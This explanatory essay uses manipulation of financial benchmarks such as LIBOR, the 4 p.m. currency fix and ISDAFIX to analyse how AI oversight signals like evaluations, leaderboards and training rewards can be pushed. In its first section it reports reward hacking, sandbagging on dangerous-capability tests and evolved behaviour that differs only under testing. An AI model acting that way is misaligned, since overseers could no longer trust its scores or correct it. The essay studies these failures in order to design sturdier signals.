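# Designing AI oversight signals that are costly to manipulate: lessons from market benchmarks, closing prices and price oracles

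## What is an oversight signal, and when does it pay to push one?

An oversight signal is a number that an overseer uses to decide how to treat an agent. The overseer may be a company that uses a test score to decide whether to release an AI model, or a training program that adjusts a model to earn more reward. The number stands in for something harder to observe, such as competence or safety, so anyone who gains from the decision has a reason to manipulate the number directly.

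Financial markets have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A market benchmark is a published rate or price that contracts refer to. In *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, Duffie and Stein (2015) give the example of a contract for gold. The buyer and seller have opposite interests in how the gold price is measured on the day they settle, and an independent figure lets them avoid a dispute. For many years the most important market benchmark was LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. According to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024), an estimated $400 trillion of financial contracts once referred to it. Banks and traders manipulated it for years, and its last versions ended on 30 September 2024.

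### The four parts of a signal

Signals of this kind combine inputs, such as separate measurements, reports or trades, into one number using a formula called the aggregation rule. That number determines a consequence for the agent or for others. The consequence may change abruptly at a certain level of the number, called a threshold, or it may simply grow with the number.

To set LIBOR, a panel of banks, 16 for most currencies, estimated each working day the rate at which they could borrow a "reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. No bank had to back its estimate with an actual loan (Hou and Skeie, 2014, *LIBOR*). The collecting agency dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Payments on loans and other contracts depended on this average.

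A price oracle supplies a price to a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger on which programs run automatically. One common use is lending. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, explains that no court enforces such a loan, so the borrower must deposit collateral, and the oracle determines what the collateral is worth. If that value falls below a set level, any outsider may trigger liquidation, the forced sale of the collateral. The program acts even on an odd price that a human lender might query first.

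An AI evaluation is a test or set of tests that scores a model, and a leaderboard ranks models by such scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a leaderboard as an election in which the test datasets are the voters and the models are the candidates. As with ballots, the same scores can produce different winners depending on the rule used to combine them. An AI evaluation may also have a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as success. A company uses a pass mark when it releases a model only if the model passes a safety test.

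A training reward works on a shorter cycle. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

| Signal | Inputs | Aggregation rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
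| LIBOR | Panel banks' estimates of their own borrowing rates | Trimmed mean | None in most loans and swaps; a set level in some options | Size of interest and derivative payments |
| A stock's closing price | Orders and trades at the end of the day | Price of a closing auction, or an average of late trades | Usually none; a set price in some derivatives | Fund valuations, derivative payments |
| A lending protocol's price oracle | Prices from one or more exchanges | Often a median or a time-weighted average | Collateral value at which liquidation begins | Automatic loan or forced sale |
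| An AI leaderboard | Scores on many tests, or users' votes | Mean, median, or average share of rivals beaten | First place, or a place near the top | Publicity and customers |
| A training reward | Test results or ratings of the model's outputs | Often a weighted sum, or plain pass or fail | A pass mark, where there is one | Change to the model's parameters |

In every row, a party with a stake in the consequence can influence the inputs. LIBOR's panel banks held contracts whose payouts depended on LIBOR. A model under training writes the outputs that the scoring rule grades.

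### Mean, median and their relatives

Much of the argument about sturdy signals concerns the aggregation rule, and a small example shows how the common rules behave. Suppose a share trades five times in a ten-minute reference window, the period that supplies the trades. The prices are 98, 100, 101, 105 and 116. The trades involve 20, 25, 49, 5 and 1 shares respectively, and the prices last 2, 1, 3, 3 and 1 minutes. Now suppose someone pushes the last price from 116 to 126 and changes nothing else.

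| Rule | How it works | Original result | After the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the prices and divide by five | 104 | 106 |
| Median | Take the middle price | 101 | 101 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest price, average the other three | 102 | 102 |
| VWAP (volume-weighted average price) | Weight each price by the shares traded at it | 100.50 | 100.60 |
| TWAP (time-weighted average price) | Weight each price by the minutes it stood | 103 | 104 |

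Hernando-Veciana notes that the mean and the median are the two extremes of the trimmed mean. Trimming nothing gives the ordinary mean, and trimming half from each end leaves only the median. VWAP hardly moves in the example because the distorted trade involved a single share. The intuition behind weighting by size is that small trades are cheap to distort, so they should count for little. *Robust Benchmark Design*, by Duffie and the economist Piotr Dworczak, provides a theoretical basis for this weighting.

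The table should not be read as a ranking. If the two lowest prices are raised to 105 instead, the median jumps from 101 to 105 while the mean rises only from 104 to 106.4. A price that the trimmed mean discards can also shift the result by changing which other prices are kept. If the first trade takes place at 120 rather than 98, the rule discards the 120 but now includes 116 in the average, and the trimmed mean rises from 102 to about 107.3. In Hernando-Veciana's analysis, which rule is most expensive to push depends on whether the cost comes from changing an input at all (a fixed cost) or from moving it far (a variable cost).

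### The profit condition

Moving a market benchmark is rarely profitable in itself. To push a price up, a trader has to buy at more than the asset is worth, and loses money on those purchases. The gain most often comes from a derivative, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Futures Glossary* defines as a contract whose price depends directly on the value of something else. In an interest-rate swap, for instance, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that follows a benchmark such as LIBOR, both on a notional sum that never changes hands. The party who receives the LIBOR payments gains whenever LIBOR rises, whatever the reason.

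What the agent gains elsewhere when the signal moves is the outside stake. The cost of manipulation is the least the agent must spend to move the signal to a given level. Writing *s* for the outside stake per unit of movement, Δ for the movement and *C*(Δ) for its cost, manipulation pays when

*s* × Δ > *C*(Δ).

Duffie and Dworczak describe the same condition in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust*, explaining that a trader can profit if the added gain on existing contracts exceeds the loss on the trades that distort the benchmark.

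If raising a price by 0.10 points costs 1 million, a trader whose position gains 20,000 for each 0.01-point rise makes 200,000 from the push and ends up 800,000 worse off. A position a hundred times larger gains 2 million for each 0.01 points, so the same push brings in 20 million, for a profit of 19 million. The trader breaks even with a position that gains 100,000 for each 0.01 points. The price is equally hard to move in both cases, so nobody can call a signal safe without knowing both its formula and how much someone could gain by moving it.

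Some traders have held positions of the larger size. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which the Swiss bank UBS agreed was accurate, describes a trader who told the bank's LIBOR submitter in March 2008 about a position that would gain or lose $2 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) the rate moved. The submitter had been considering a yen rate of 0.97 percent, but on the day that mattered the bank reported 1.00 percent. The final rate was the average of the middle eight submissions, so raising one bank's submission by three basis points could raise the final rate by at most three eighths of a basis point. In a criminal complaint the same year, the department put the extra profit for that day at about $793,000, roughly what three eighths of a basis point would yield on the position in the bank's trading records, which was worth $2.1 million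 per basis point. The complaint is an allegation, and the UK Supreme Court has since quashed the trader's British fraud conviction, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's guilt.

Manipulating a survey carries different costs from manipulating a traded price. A bank could answer the LIBOR question falsely without making a losing trade, so the main restraint was the risk of getting caught. According to the US Department of Justice, a UBS submitter once agreed in 2007 to misstate a rate slightly but refused to go seven basis points from the truth, for fear that the bank would be banned. This kind of risk belongs in *C*(Δ) along with trading losses and fees, though it is much harder to quantify.

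The cost of manipulating a traded price depends heavily on the market's liquidity. In a liquid market, only large orders have much effect on the price. *Oracles*, part of the documentation for the blockchain exchange Uniswap, gives the rule of thumb that the cost of manipulating a simple time-weighted average price (TWAP) grows roughly in proportion to both the exchange's liquidity and the length of the reference window.

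A benchmark is vulnerable when the market that supplies its inputs is much smaller than the market that settles on it. Duffie and Stein compared about $1 billion a day of bank borrowing at the three-month term with roughly $100 trillion of outstanding swaps that referred to three-month LIBOR. As they acknowledge, this compares a daily flow with a stock, but even the daily trade in LIBOR derivatives was about a thousand times the borrowing behind the rate. They concluded that no improvement in the averaging method could make a rate based on so little borrowing robust, and that much of the derivatives trade should move to a different market benchmark. In terms of the inequality, they wanted to reduce *s* as well as raise *C*.

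When a decision depends on a threshold, the agent receives the whole gain once the signal crosses it, rather than a little for each hundredth the signal moves. Pushing is then worthwhile if that gain exceeds the cost of moving the signal the remaining distance, and this cost is lowest for an agent just short of the threshold. Hernando-Veciana therefore judges an aggregation rule by the minimum cost of moving the result to a given price, with the liquidation of a loan as the motivating case.

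The agent may also want the number to be low. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some banks understated their borrowing costs in their LIBOR submissions to look sound, a motive separate from profiting on derivatives. The AI counterpart is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. It could be advantageous wherever a high score on a dangerous skill would block a model's release.

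### Who does the pushing

A strategic agent is one that chooses its actions partly for their effect on the signal. The familiar example is a trader, whose outside stake is money and whose cost of pushing the signal is mostly money too. Both leave records that an investigator can later compare.

An AI developer's stake in a score is less direct than that of a trader whose contract pays a fixed sum per point. Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. The developer also has different ways to raise the score, such as including the test material in a model's training or exploiting chance. Leaderboards rank noisy estimates, so the top score tends to be partly luck even when no one manipulates it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that the leader's score needed a downward correction of more than one percentage point in seven of 14 AI evaluations.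 A developer who may submit several versions and publish only the best can deliberately benefit from this luck, even if the versions are identical. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a small group of companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and that in a simulation the best of ten private versions scored about 100 points higher.

The third agent is a model under training, which can push the signal without intending to. The CFTC's glossary defines manipulation as a "planned operation, transaction, or practice" that produces an artificial price, but training involves no such plan on the model's part. Some of its outputs score well for reasons the designer did not foresee, and the training program makes such outputs more common. After enough rounds, the model behaves as though it had worked out how to beat the scoring rule, a result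 researchers call reward hacking.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a biological parallel. Some weeds have come to resemble the crops they grow among, because farmers pulled up the plants that looked like weeds and left the rest to reproduce. The paper also describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid fast replication, so they checked replication rates during test episodes. The population evolved to replicate fast everywhere except in the tests, even though no organism knew that there was a test.

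More capable models may also recognise a test and reason about it, but the profit condition covers both routes if its terms are read loosely. For a model in training, the gain is the reinforcement from a high score, and the cost is closer to how hard the trick is to stumble on than to any expense. This changes how deterrence works. A trader can weigh a possible fine before acting, but a penalty affects a model's training only if the scoring rule detects the behaviour and lowers the score.

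## How were interest-rate and currency benchmarks moved?

LIBOR was unusually easy to move because its inputs were opinions. In the late 2000s the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, published it for ten currencies and for borrowing periods from overnight to a year, with a separate panel of banks for each currency. The UK Supreme Court described the daily routine in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), which overturned two traders' convictions for influencing such rates. Between 11:00 and 11:10 each morning, an employee at each bank, called the submitter, sent in the bank's figures. The data company Thomson Reuters then calculated the trimmed mean. On most days the submitter had no fresh loan to go by and relied on indirect evidence, such as the bank's last loan, prices in related markets or a broker's forecast of LIBOR.

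EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, had a larger panel of up to 48 banks and an even vaguer question. Each bank estimated the rate at which one "prime bank" was offering to lend to another, a term the rules did not define. The calculation dropped the top and bottom 15 percent of the estimates and averaged the rest.

### Two motives for a false figure

Some banks submitted rates that were too low because they wanted to look creditworthy. The organisers published each bank's LIBOR submission individually, and during the crisis of 2007–2009 a high figure could be a sign that a bank was in trouble. Duffie and Stein note that such a signal could raise a bank's funding costs or, at worst, start a run. The submissions were closer together than seemed realistic, which helped prompt the first press reports of manipulation in 2008.

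It is less certain how far the banks understated their borrowing costs. Duffie and Stein cite research that found a substantial and persistent downward bias. However, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) point out in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* that one of the same studies found odd patterns but no clear proof. Researchers had compared LIBOR submissions with the price of insurance against each bank's default, and that price also depends on how easily the insurance trades.

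The other motive was profit on derivatives, which could come from a higher or a lower rate. The Supreme Court's judgment gives an example from November 2005. Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told the bank's dollar submitter in London that the traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion and would prefer it higher. The submitter had expected to report 4.29 percent but reported 4.295. The other seven figures in the middle half of the panel were all 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063 rather than 4.29. One month's interest on $15 billion at that difference is about $7,800. The gain was small, but the bank gave up nothing in the market to get it, and a new LIBOR was set every working day. A US appeals court reversed Connolly's fraud conviction in 2022, though its judgment quotes the messages.

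The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published similar messages in its 2012 order against Barclays, and Duffie and Stein reproduce several of them. In one, a senior trader wanted a low one-month rate and a high three-month rate on the same day. In another, a trader wanted the submitter to keep the three-month rate low for the next three settings and then push it up hard. The desired direction depended on what the traders held, so an outsider who saw only the submissions could not tell which way a bank wanted the rate to go.

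Some banks had far more at stake than Connolly's traders did that day. According to Eisl and colleagues, Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it would gain or lose €68 million for each basis point that LIBOR or EURIBOR moved. They report that the first large penalties came in 2012, when the CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting of the two rates. UBS settled for $1.5 billion that December.

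### Why trimming did not protect the rate

A single bank can move a trimmed mean even when its own figure is excluded from the average. Suppose eight banks submit rates from 3.00 to 3.07 percent in steps of 0.01, and the rule drops the two highest and two lowest. The remaining four average 3.035 percent. If the lowest bank reports 3.10 instead of 3.00, its figure is still dropped, but the middle four rates now run from 3.03 to 3.06 and their average rises to 3.045 percent.

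| | Dropped at the bottom | Averaged | Dropped at the top | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 3.00, 3.01 | 3.02, 3.03, 3.04, 3.05 | 3.06, 3.07 | 3.035 |
| Lowest bank reports 3.10 | 3.01, 3.02 | 3.03, 3.04, 3.05, 3.06 | 3.07, 3.10 | 3.045 |

The average rises by one basis point even though the rule discards the false figure. The bank's move from the bottom of the ranking to the top brings another bank's 3.06 into the average and pushes a third bank's 3.02 out.

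Trimming does limit how far one false report can move the result. The result would be 3.045 percent whether the bank reported 3.06, 3.10 or 30 percent, whereas a report of 30 percent would raise a plain mean by more than three percentage points. But a report of 3.10 percent would raise a plain mean by only 1.25 basis points, hardly more than it would raise the trimmed mean. Trimming therefore protects well against typing errors and absurd claims, but poorly against the small distortions that the traders were asking for.

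This also means a bank gains nothing by going past the cut-off, and a more extreme figure is more likely to attract attention. Eisl and colleagues describe work by the economists Snider and Youle, who reasoned that manipulated submissions should therefore cluster near the cut-off points and found evidence that they did.

Eisl and colleagues demonstrate the flaw with the actual submissions for three-month Australian dollar LIBOR on 29 June 2012. Seven banks submitted figures from 3.90 to 4.03 percent. Dropping the highest and lowest, as the rule required, gave a rate of 4.004 percent. If the lowest bank had submitted the same figure as the highest, the rate would have been 4.012 percent.

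They then repeated the exercise for about 1,900 trading days between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day they raised the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest and recalculated the rate under several rules. The table gives the average change in basis points. Panel sizes varied over the period, and the figures in brackets are the sizes on its last day.

| Three-month rate (banks on panel) | False submissions | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
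|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR (7) | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US dollar LIBOR (18) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| EURIBOR (43) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

These numbers measure potential rather than actual manipulation by banks. They are close to a worst case because the calculation always treats the bank with the most room to move as the one that lies. A bank in the middle of the range would have had less effect.

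For the dollar and the euro, the median moved least, but it doesn't always move less than the trimmed mean. In the eight-bank example above, both rise by a full basis point. When one bank jumps from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the trimmed mean rises by the average gap between neighbouring figures across the middle section, while the median rises by the gap at the centre. In the example, all the gaps are equal. For the median to move less on the real panels, the central figures must usually have been closer together than the others in the middle section.

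The median loses its advantage in the small Australian panel. If three of seven banks move to the top, the median becomes the highest submission, and the plain mean is the least bad of the three rules. Eisl and colleagues concluded that no formula could make up for such a small panel. They also tested picking one submission at random from those left after trimming. This made the outcome less predictable, but on average a false submission moved it about as much as it moved the trimmed mean.

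A larger panel helped under every rule, but LIBOR's panel was hard to expand. Each bank reported its own borrowing cost, so adding weaker banks would have changed what the rate measured. EURIBOR could include more banks because they all estimated the rate for the same hypothetical prime bank.

Attempts to move a rate were more effective when people colluded, and not all of the colluders had to be on the panel. According to the Supreme Court, submitters often relied on brokers for information about the market, and some brokers who earned large commissions from a trader were willing to help move the rate. A broker's misleading suggestion could influence the submissions of several banks at once, including banks that were not trying to manipulate the rate.

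Trimming also gave less protection when banks' borrowing costs spread apart. Before July 2007, three false submissions would have moved the trimmed mean for the dollar by an average of 0.16 basis points. From then until mid-2012, they would have moved it by an average of 2.15 basis points. The formula had not changed, but replacing one bank's figure with another's made more difference because the figures were further apart.

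The same spread made manipulation hard to detect. The gap between the highest and lowest dollar submissions averaged about 12 basis points over the whole period and exceeded 100 around the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Banks constantly changed rank for legitimate reasons. Eisl and colleagues judged it almost impossible to prove manipulation from the submissions alone, and investigators relied on emails and recorded calls.

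### A small market under a very large one

To explain how so many contracts came to depend on so little borrowing, Duffie and Stein start in 1969, when a group of London banks introduced LIBOR to attract international borrowers. A rate that tracks banks' funding costs suits a bank that makes loans, because the bank collects more interest when its own borrowing becomes more expensive.

Most derivatives traders had no such need. They wanted to hedge or bet on the general level of interest rates, and the part of LIBOR that reflected banks' credit risk was a slight nuisance to them. They used LIBOR anyway because everyone else did. Trading is cheaper and counterparties are easier to find in a busy market, so each new user made LIBOR more attractive to the next.

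As a result, a trader could easily build an enormous position in derivatives whose value depended on very few loans. In the records of one large financial firm, Duffie and Stein found only 25 to 30 three-month borrowings by banks on a typical day, and a handful on the quietest days. These came to about $1 billion a day, which they compared with $100 trillion of swaps. The records covered a little under half of the market, so the true total was probably more than $2 billion a day, which is still a tiny fraction of the swaps.

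It also explains why they did not expect switching from opinions to real transactions to be enough. A trader with a large position could distort the transactions themselves by arranging for someone to borrow or lend a little more aggressively than usual.

### When the inputs were real trades

The main currency benchmark was already based on trades. The WM Company published it for 4 p.m. London time, and dealers called it "the fix". Currencies had the deep market that LIBOR lacked, with trillions of dollars traded a day, but the fix counted only trades made in a one-minute window around 4 p.m. Many investors had asked to trade at exactly that time.

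Clients who can't watch the market can't tell whether a dealer's price is fair, so they have good reason to trade at a published rate. Duffie and Stein describe how such clients would ask a dealer to buy or sell currency at the 4 p.m. rate, whatever it turned out to be, with no added fee or margin. The dealer took on the risk of having to obtain the currency at a worse price.

A dealer who has promised to sell a client €100 million at the 4 p.m. fix has to obtain the euros. If the dealer buys them beforehand at an average of $1.3500 and the fix is $1.3505, the dealer makes $50,000. The dealer's own purchases just before 4 p.m. help push the fix up. The outside stake here is the client's order rather than a derivative.

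Some buying ahead of the fix is ordinary hedging, but the same trades can also be used to manipulate it. Duffie and Stein report that an international review recommended curbing the practice whether or not it was malicious.

A dealer who acts alone and buys euros before the fix can lose money if another dealer has large orders in the opposite direction and the fix falls. LIBOR submitters did not face this risk. Traders at several banks reduced it by telling one another about their clients' orders in private chat rooms and coordinating their trades. In November 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks £1.1 billion over failings in their currency trading, and the CFTC fined the same five more than $1.4 billion. In May 2015, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros.

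ISDAFIX, a daily measure of the market's fixed rate for interest-rate swaps, used both market data and dealers' submissions. It determined the cash payments on many options to enter such swaps. Each morning in New York, a broker took a reference rate from 11 a.m. trades and firm quotes and sent it to a panel of dealers, who could confirm it or submit their own figures for a trimmed average. The CFTC found that Barclays traders had tried to move the rate by trading swaps at 11 a.m. to shift the reference rate and by skewing the bank's submissions. It fined Barclays $115 million in 2015 and Citibank $250 million the next year. Investors alleged in a civil suit that the dealers had colluded, and the banks settled without a trial for about $500 million in total.

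Using real trades made a benchmark more costly to manipulate, since a dealer could lose money on them. Currency dealers still found manipulation worthwhile because the benchmark window was short and they could share information about upcoming orders.

### What is a "genuine" submission?

The British prosecutions over LIBOR and EURIBOR depended on whether the submissions were false. Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then for the US bank Citigroup. Carlo Palombo traded euro derivatives for Barclays in London. English juries convicted both of conspiracy to defraud, Hayes in 2015 and Palombo in 2019. Hayes served five and a half years in prison, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, the public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

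Hayes admitted asking submitters for high or low figures to suit his trades. He said in his defence that he meant high or low within the range at which the bank could have borrowed. If cash had traded that morning at rates between, say, 1.21 and 1.25 percent, he regarded each of those rates as a true answer and was asking the submitter to choose the one that helped him.

The trial judge did not let the jury consider that argument. He told them that, as a matter of law, a submission that took any account of trading advantage could not be a genuine assessment of the bank's borrowing rate, even if the submitter would have given the same figure anyway. Because Hayes had admitted making the requests, the jury only had to decide whether he had been dishonest.

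In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was wrong. A LIBOR submission expressed an opinion, which is false only if the submitter doesn't hold it. Whether the submitter held it is a question of fact, which the jury decides in a criminal trial. A jury could infer from evidence of a trading motive that the figure was not the submitter's real opinion, but the judge could not make that inference for them.

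The Supreme Court also held that the LIBOR question could have more than one correct answer. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that only the cheapest rate could be right, because a bank with several offers would take the cheapest. The Supreme Court agreed that this holds for a bank with real offers, but the LIBOR question was usually hypothetical. A submitter who believed the bank would have paid between 2.50 and 2.53 percent had no reason to assume the lowest figure, and the rule that each bank must submit one number did not make the other numbers in the range untrue.

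The UK Supreme Court's judgment is narrower than the American decision that had prompted the review of both cases. The US appeals court reversed Connolly's conviction, holding that a submission was not false if the bank could have borrowed at that rate, whatever the motive for choosing it. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate, so under that test nobody could ever prove that an inflated figure was false. Under English law the test is what the submitter believed, so someone who reports a possible rate without believing in it can still be convicted.

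The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted each of the two men. It also accepted that LIBOR's published definition did not allow a bank to consider its own trading profits. But it said that departing from the definition was not the same as misstating an opinion, which the prosecution had to prove. The EURIBOR code was a contract under Belgian law, so a bank that let its trading interests influence a submission was in breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime in England.

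The Serious Fraud Office, which had brought the cases, decided not to seek retrials. On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (2026) explains that nothing distinguished those cases from the first two. Prosecutors did not oppose the appeals, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). Two days later the court overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader, as Harris-Davison reported in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026). The office prosecuted 20 people over these rates. Juries acquitted 11, and the courts have now quashed eight of the nine convictions.

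The law firm HSF Kramer says the case for fraud would have been much stronger if prosecutors could have shown that a figure lay outside the range a submitter could honestly have given. In 2012, after the conduct in these cases, Parliament created a specific offence of making false or misleading statements to set a market benchmark. The offence covers recklessness as well as knowing falsehood, but prosecutors still have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is difficult when the statement is an opinion.

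The difficulty began with the wording of the LIBOR question. Banks had to say at what rate they *could* borrow, and several answers were usually defensible, so a bank with an outside stake could pick the most profitable one without saying anything that others could prove false. If banks had been asked at what rate they *did* borrow, an investigator could have checked the answers against their records, although on most days there would have been no loan to report. AI oversight involves a similar choice between asking a developer how dangerous it thinks its own model is, which also allows several defensible answers, and asking for the model's score on a specified test, which an outsider can try to reproduce.

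## Which reforms made those benchmarks harder to move, and what did they cost?

After the scandals, the administrator of the currency fix kept the formula but lengthened the reference window. ISDAFIX dropped its panel of dealers and was instead calculated from live market quotes. LIBOR was replaced by rates from much larger markets.

### A longer window for the currency fix

On 15 February 2015 the window for the 4 p.m. London fix grew from one minute to five, running from 3:57:30 to 4:02:30. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had recommended the change the previous September.

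*Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), assessed the results. It used the full order book of Thomson Reuters Matching, one of the trading platforms that supply prices for the fix, with codes identifying 838 separate trading entities. The data covered five currency pairs from late 2012 to mid-2015 and in the first half of 2017. Earlier researchers had mostly worked from prices alone.

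The formula already had some protection against odd trades. Each second, the administrator picks one trade from each platform by a confidential method. At the end of the window, it takes the median of the trades at the buying price and the median of those at the selling price, and sets the fix midway between them. A huge trade counts no more than a small one, and traders can't know which of their trades will be picked.

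Evans and colleagues tested the benefit of the longer window by simulating random second-by-second price movements. They distorted five of the prices, drawing each distortion from a distribution with ten times the variance of an ordinary one-second move. They compared the median with and without the distortions, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. In the one-minute window, the typical effect ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 pips, depending on the currency's volatility. A pip is 0.0001 on the exchange rate, or one basis point when the rate is 1. The five-minute window roughly halved the effect because it contained 300 prices instead of 60. This was a small gain, since the effect was under one basis point in both windows.

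The dealers in the scandal traded in large volumes and moved the market itself, whereas a distorted price in the simulation does not affect the next one. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that their test does not cover dealers who share client information or spread false news.

Price reversals are more relevant to that kind of conduct. If dealers push a currency up into the fix and then stop buying, the price should fall back. The researchers compared the price change from the quarter-hour before the fix to the fix with the change from the fix to the quarter-hour after. The two tended to go in opposite directions in most quarters from 2012 to 2014, but this pattern largely vanished from 2015. The timing is consistent with the longer window having reduced reversals, but they had been weakening for some time and the collusion had presumably ended by then. The researchers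 make no causal claim. They also found no change in how closely the fix matched the day's average price.

### What the longer window cost

Many users of the fix want to trade at exactly that rate. An index fund, for example, values its foreign holdings at the fix, so any gap between the fix and the price it gets makes its return differ from the index's. Evans and colleagues call the ability to trade at the fix "attainability". A gap of one basis point on a $100 million order is $10,000. The gaps should average to zero over time, but a fund manager still has to explain the large ones.

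A longer window makes the fix harder for traders to match. The fix is a median of sampled prices, while a trader gets the average price of a few trades, and the two drift apart as the market moves. A randomly moving price typically wanders √5, or about 2.2, times as far in five minutes as in one, and in the simulation the gap between the trader's price and the fix, called the tracking error, grew by the same factor. Splitting an order into five trades cut this error by about 60 percent, but the platform's minimum trade of one million units stopped smaller participants from splitting theirs.

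The actual increase was often larger. The table shows the root mean square gap, in basis points, between the fix and the average price of all trades in the window, for the three months before and after the change. This measure gives extra weight to large gaps.

| Currency pair | One-minute window | Five-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| Pound / US dollar | 0.81 | 6.71 |
| Australian dollar / US dollar | 1.06 | 11.57 |
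| Euro / US dollar | 1.38 | 3.22 |
| Euro / Hungarian forint | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Euro / Swedish krona | 2.47 | 1.65 |

Evans and colleagues put the increase for the largest currencies at two to five times, although their figures are roughly eight times for the pound and roughly eleven times for the Australian dollar. They attribute part of the increase to wider spreads between buying and selling prices, and they did not adjust the comparison for changes in volatility.

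Later data suggest that the lasting cost was much smaller. Benenchia, Galati and Lepone (2025), in *To fix or not to fix, the Fix*, examined six currency pairs from February 2015 to the end of 2023, using data from the company that now administers the fix. They published their research plan in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results. The gap between a five-minute fix and the average price in the window had a standard deviation of less than one pip for every pair. They reconstructed the fix and used a different average, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, the earlier gaps of seven or eleven basis points look more like a feature of those first three months than a permanent cost.

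Benenchia and colleagues also tested windows of 10 and 20 minutes. They measured robustness by comparing the rate with and without the administrator's checks for outliers. On average, the longer windows changed the difference between the two rates by about a tenth of a pip or less, improving robustness in some currencies and reducing it in others. Price reversals remained mostly absent except in a few quarters, mainly in 2020 and 2021. They concluded that extending the window further would probably not be worth the disruption.

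Most users who responded to the administrator's consultation agreed, calling five minutes "about right", Lambert (2022) reported in *Want Change at the Fix?*. The trade publication that carried the report has argued for 20 minutes, on the grounds that month-end orders are so large that they move the price against the clients who place them. The Full FX's *The Last Look…* put the average saving from a 20-minute calculation at about $555 per $1 million traded on the last day of the month, across nine currency pairs and 52 months. That is more than five basis points, far more than the differences in Benenchia and colleagues' tests, but the two measure different things, since a rate can follow the market closely for five minutes while clients' own orders are moving the market.

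The longer window also changed who traded in it. High-frequency firms, which use computers to trade within fractions of a second, nearly doubled the volume they traded at other participants' quoted prices during the fix. Dealers had begun to spread their orders evenly across the five minutes, often using algorithms, and some market participants worried that faster traders could detect the pattern and trade ahead of it. In the pound and the Australian dollar, quoted spreads widened by 6 to 7 percent and the amount available at the best price fell by more than a fifth. The spreads that traders actually paid did not rise, perhaps because the algorithms timed trades well.

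### Live quotes in place of a panel

ISDAFIX became the ICE Swap Rate on 31 March 2015. *The power of benchmarks*, by Aquilina, Steffen and colleagues, explains that randomised snapshots of the order books on several trading venues replaced submissions from a panel of 16 banks. An order book lists firm offers, so a dealer who posts a misleading price risks having someone accept it. The dealer also can't limit that risk by posting the price only when a snapshot is taken, because the timing is random.

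The FCA's economists measured whether the rate became more accurate and whether swaps became cheaper to trade. Neither directly measures what manipulation would cost. *Benchmark regulation and market quality* (Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues) describes the effect on accuracy as neutral to positive. *The impact of bringing additional benchmarks into the regulatory and supervisory regime* (Ysusi, Pirrone and Suntheim, 2018) reports an improvement in accuracy of 12 to 68 percent, depending on which period around 11 a.m. is compared with the rate.

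The evidence on trading costs is stronger because it includes a control group. The cost of buying and then selling a ten-year dollar swap on one large venue fell from 0.78 to 0.70 basis points. Costs fell less for the control group, twelve-year swaps, which have no published official rate. Aquilina and colleagues estimated savings of about $7 million over nine months on that one contract and venue. Part of the improvement came three trading days before the switch, when the number of participants reached a record. Traders may have been preparing for the new rate, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to the new formula.

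A rate that depends on live quotes can't be published when there are too few of them, whereas a panel of banks can always supply a number, even without a market to support it. According to Ysusi and colleagues, the Swiss franc version disappeared, and on some days the administrator could not publish rates for less active maturities. Two firms had to stop selling products that used the missing rates.

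### From LIBOR to SOFR

Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. The administrator dropped the currencies and borrowing periods with the fewest transactions. It also began waiting three months before publishing each bank's submission, which left the formula unchanged but gave banks less reason to report a low rate in order to look healthy.

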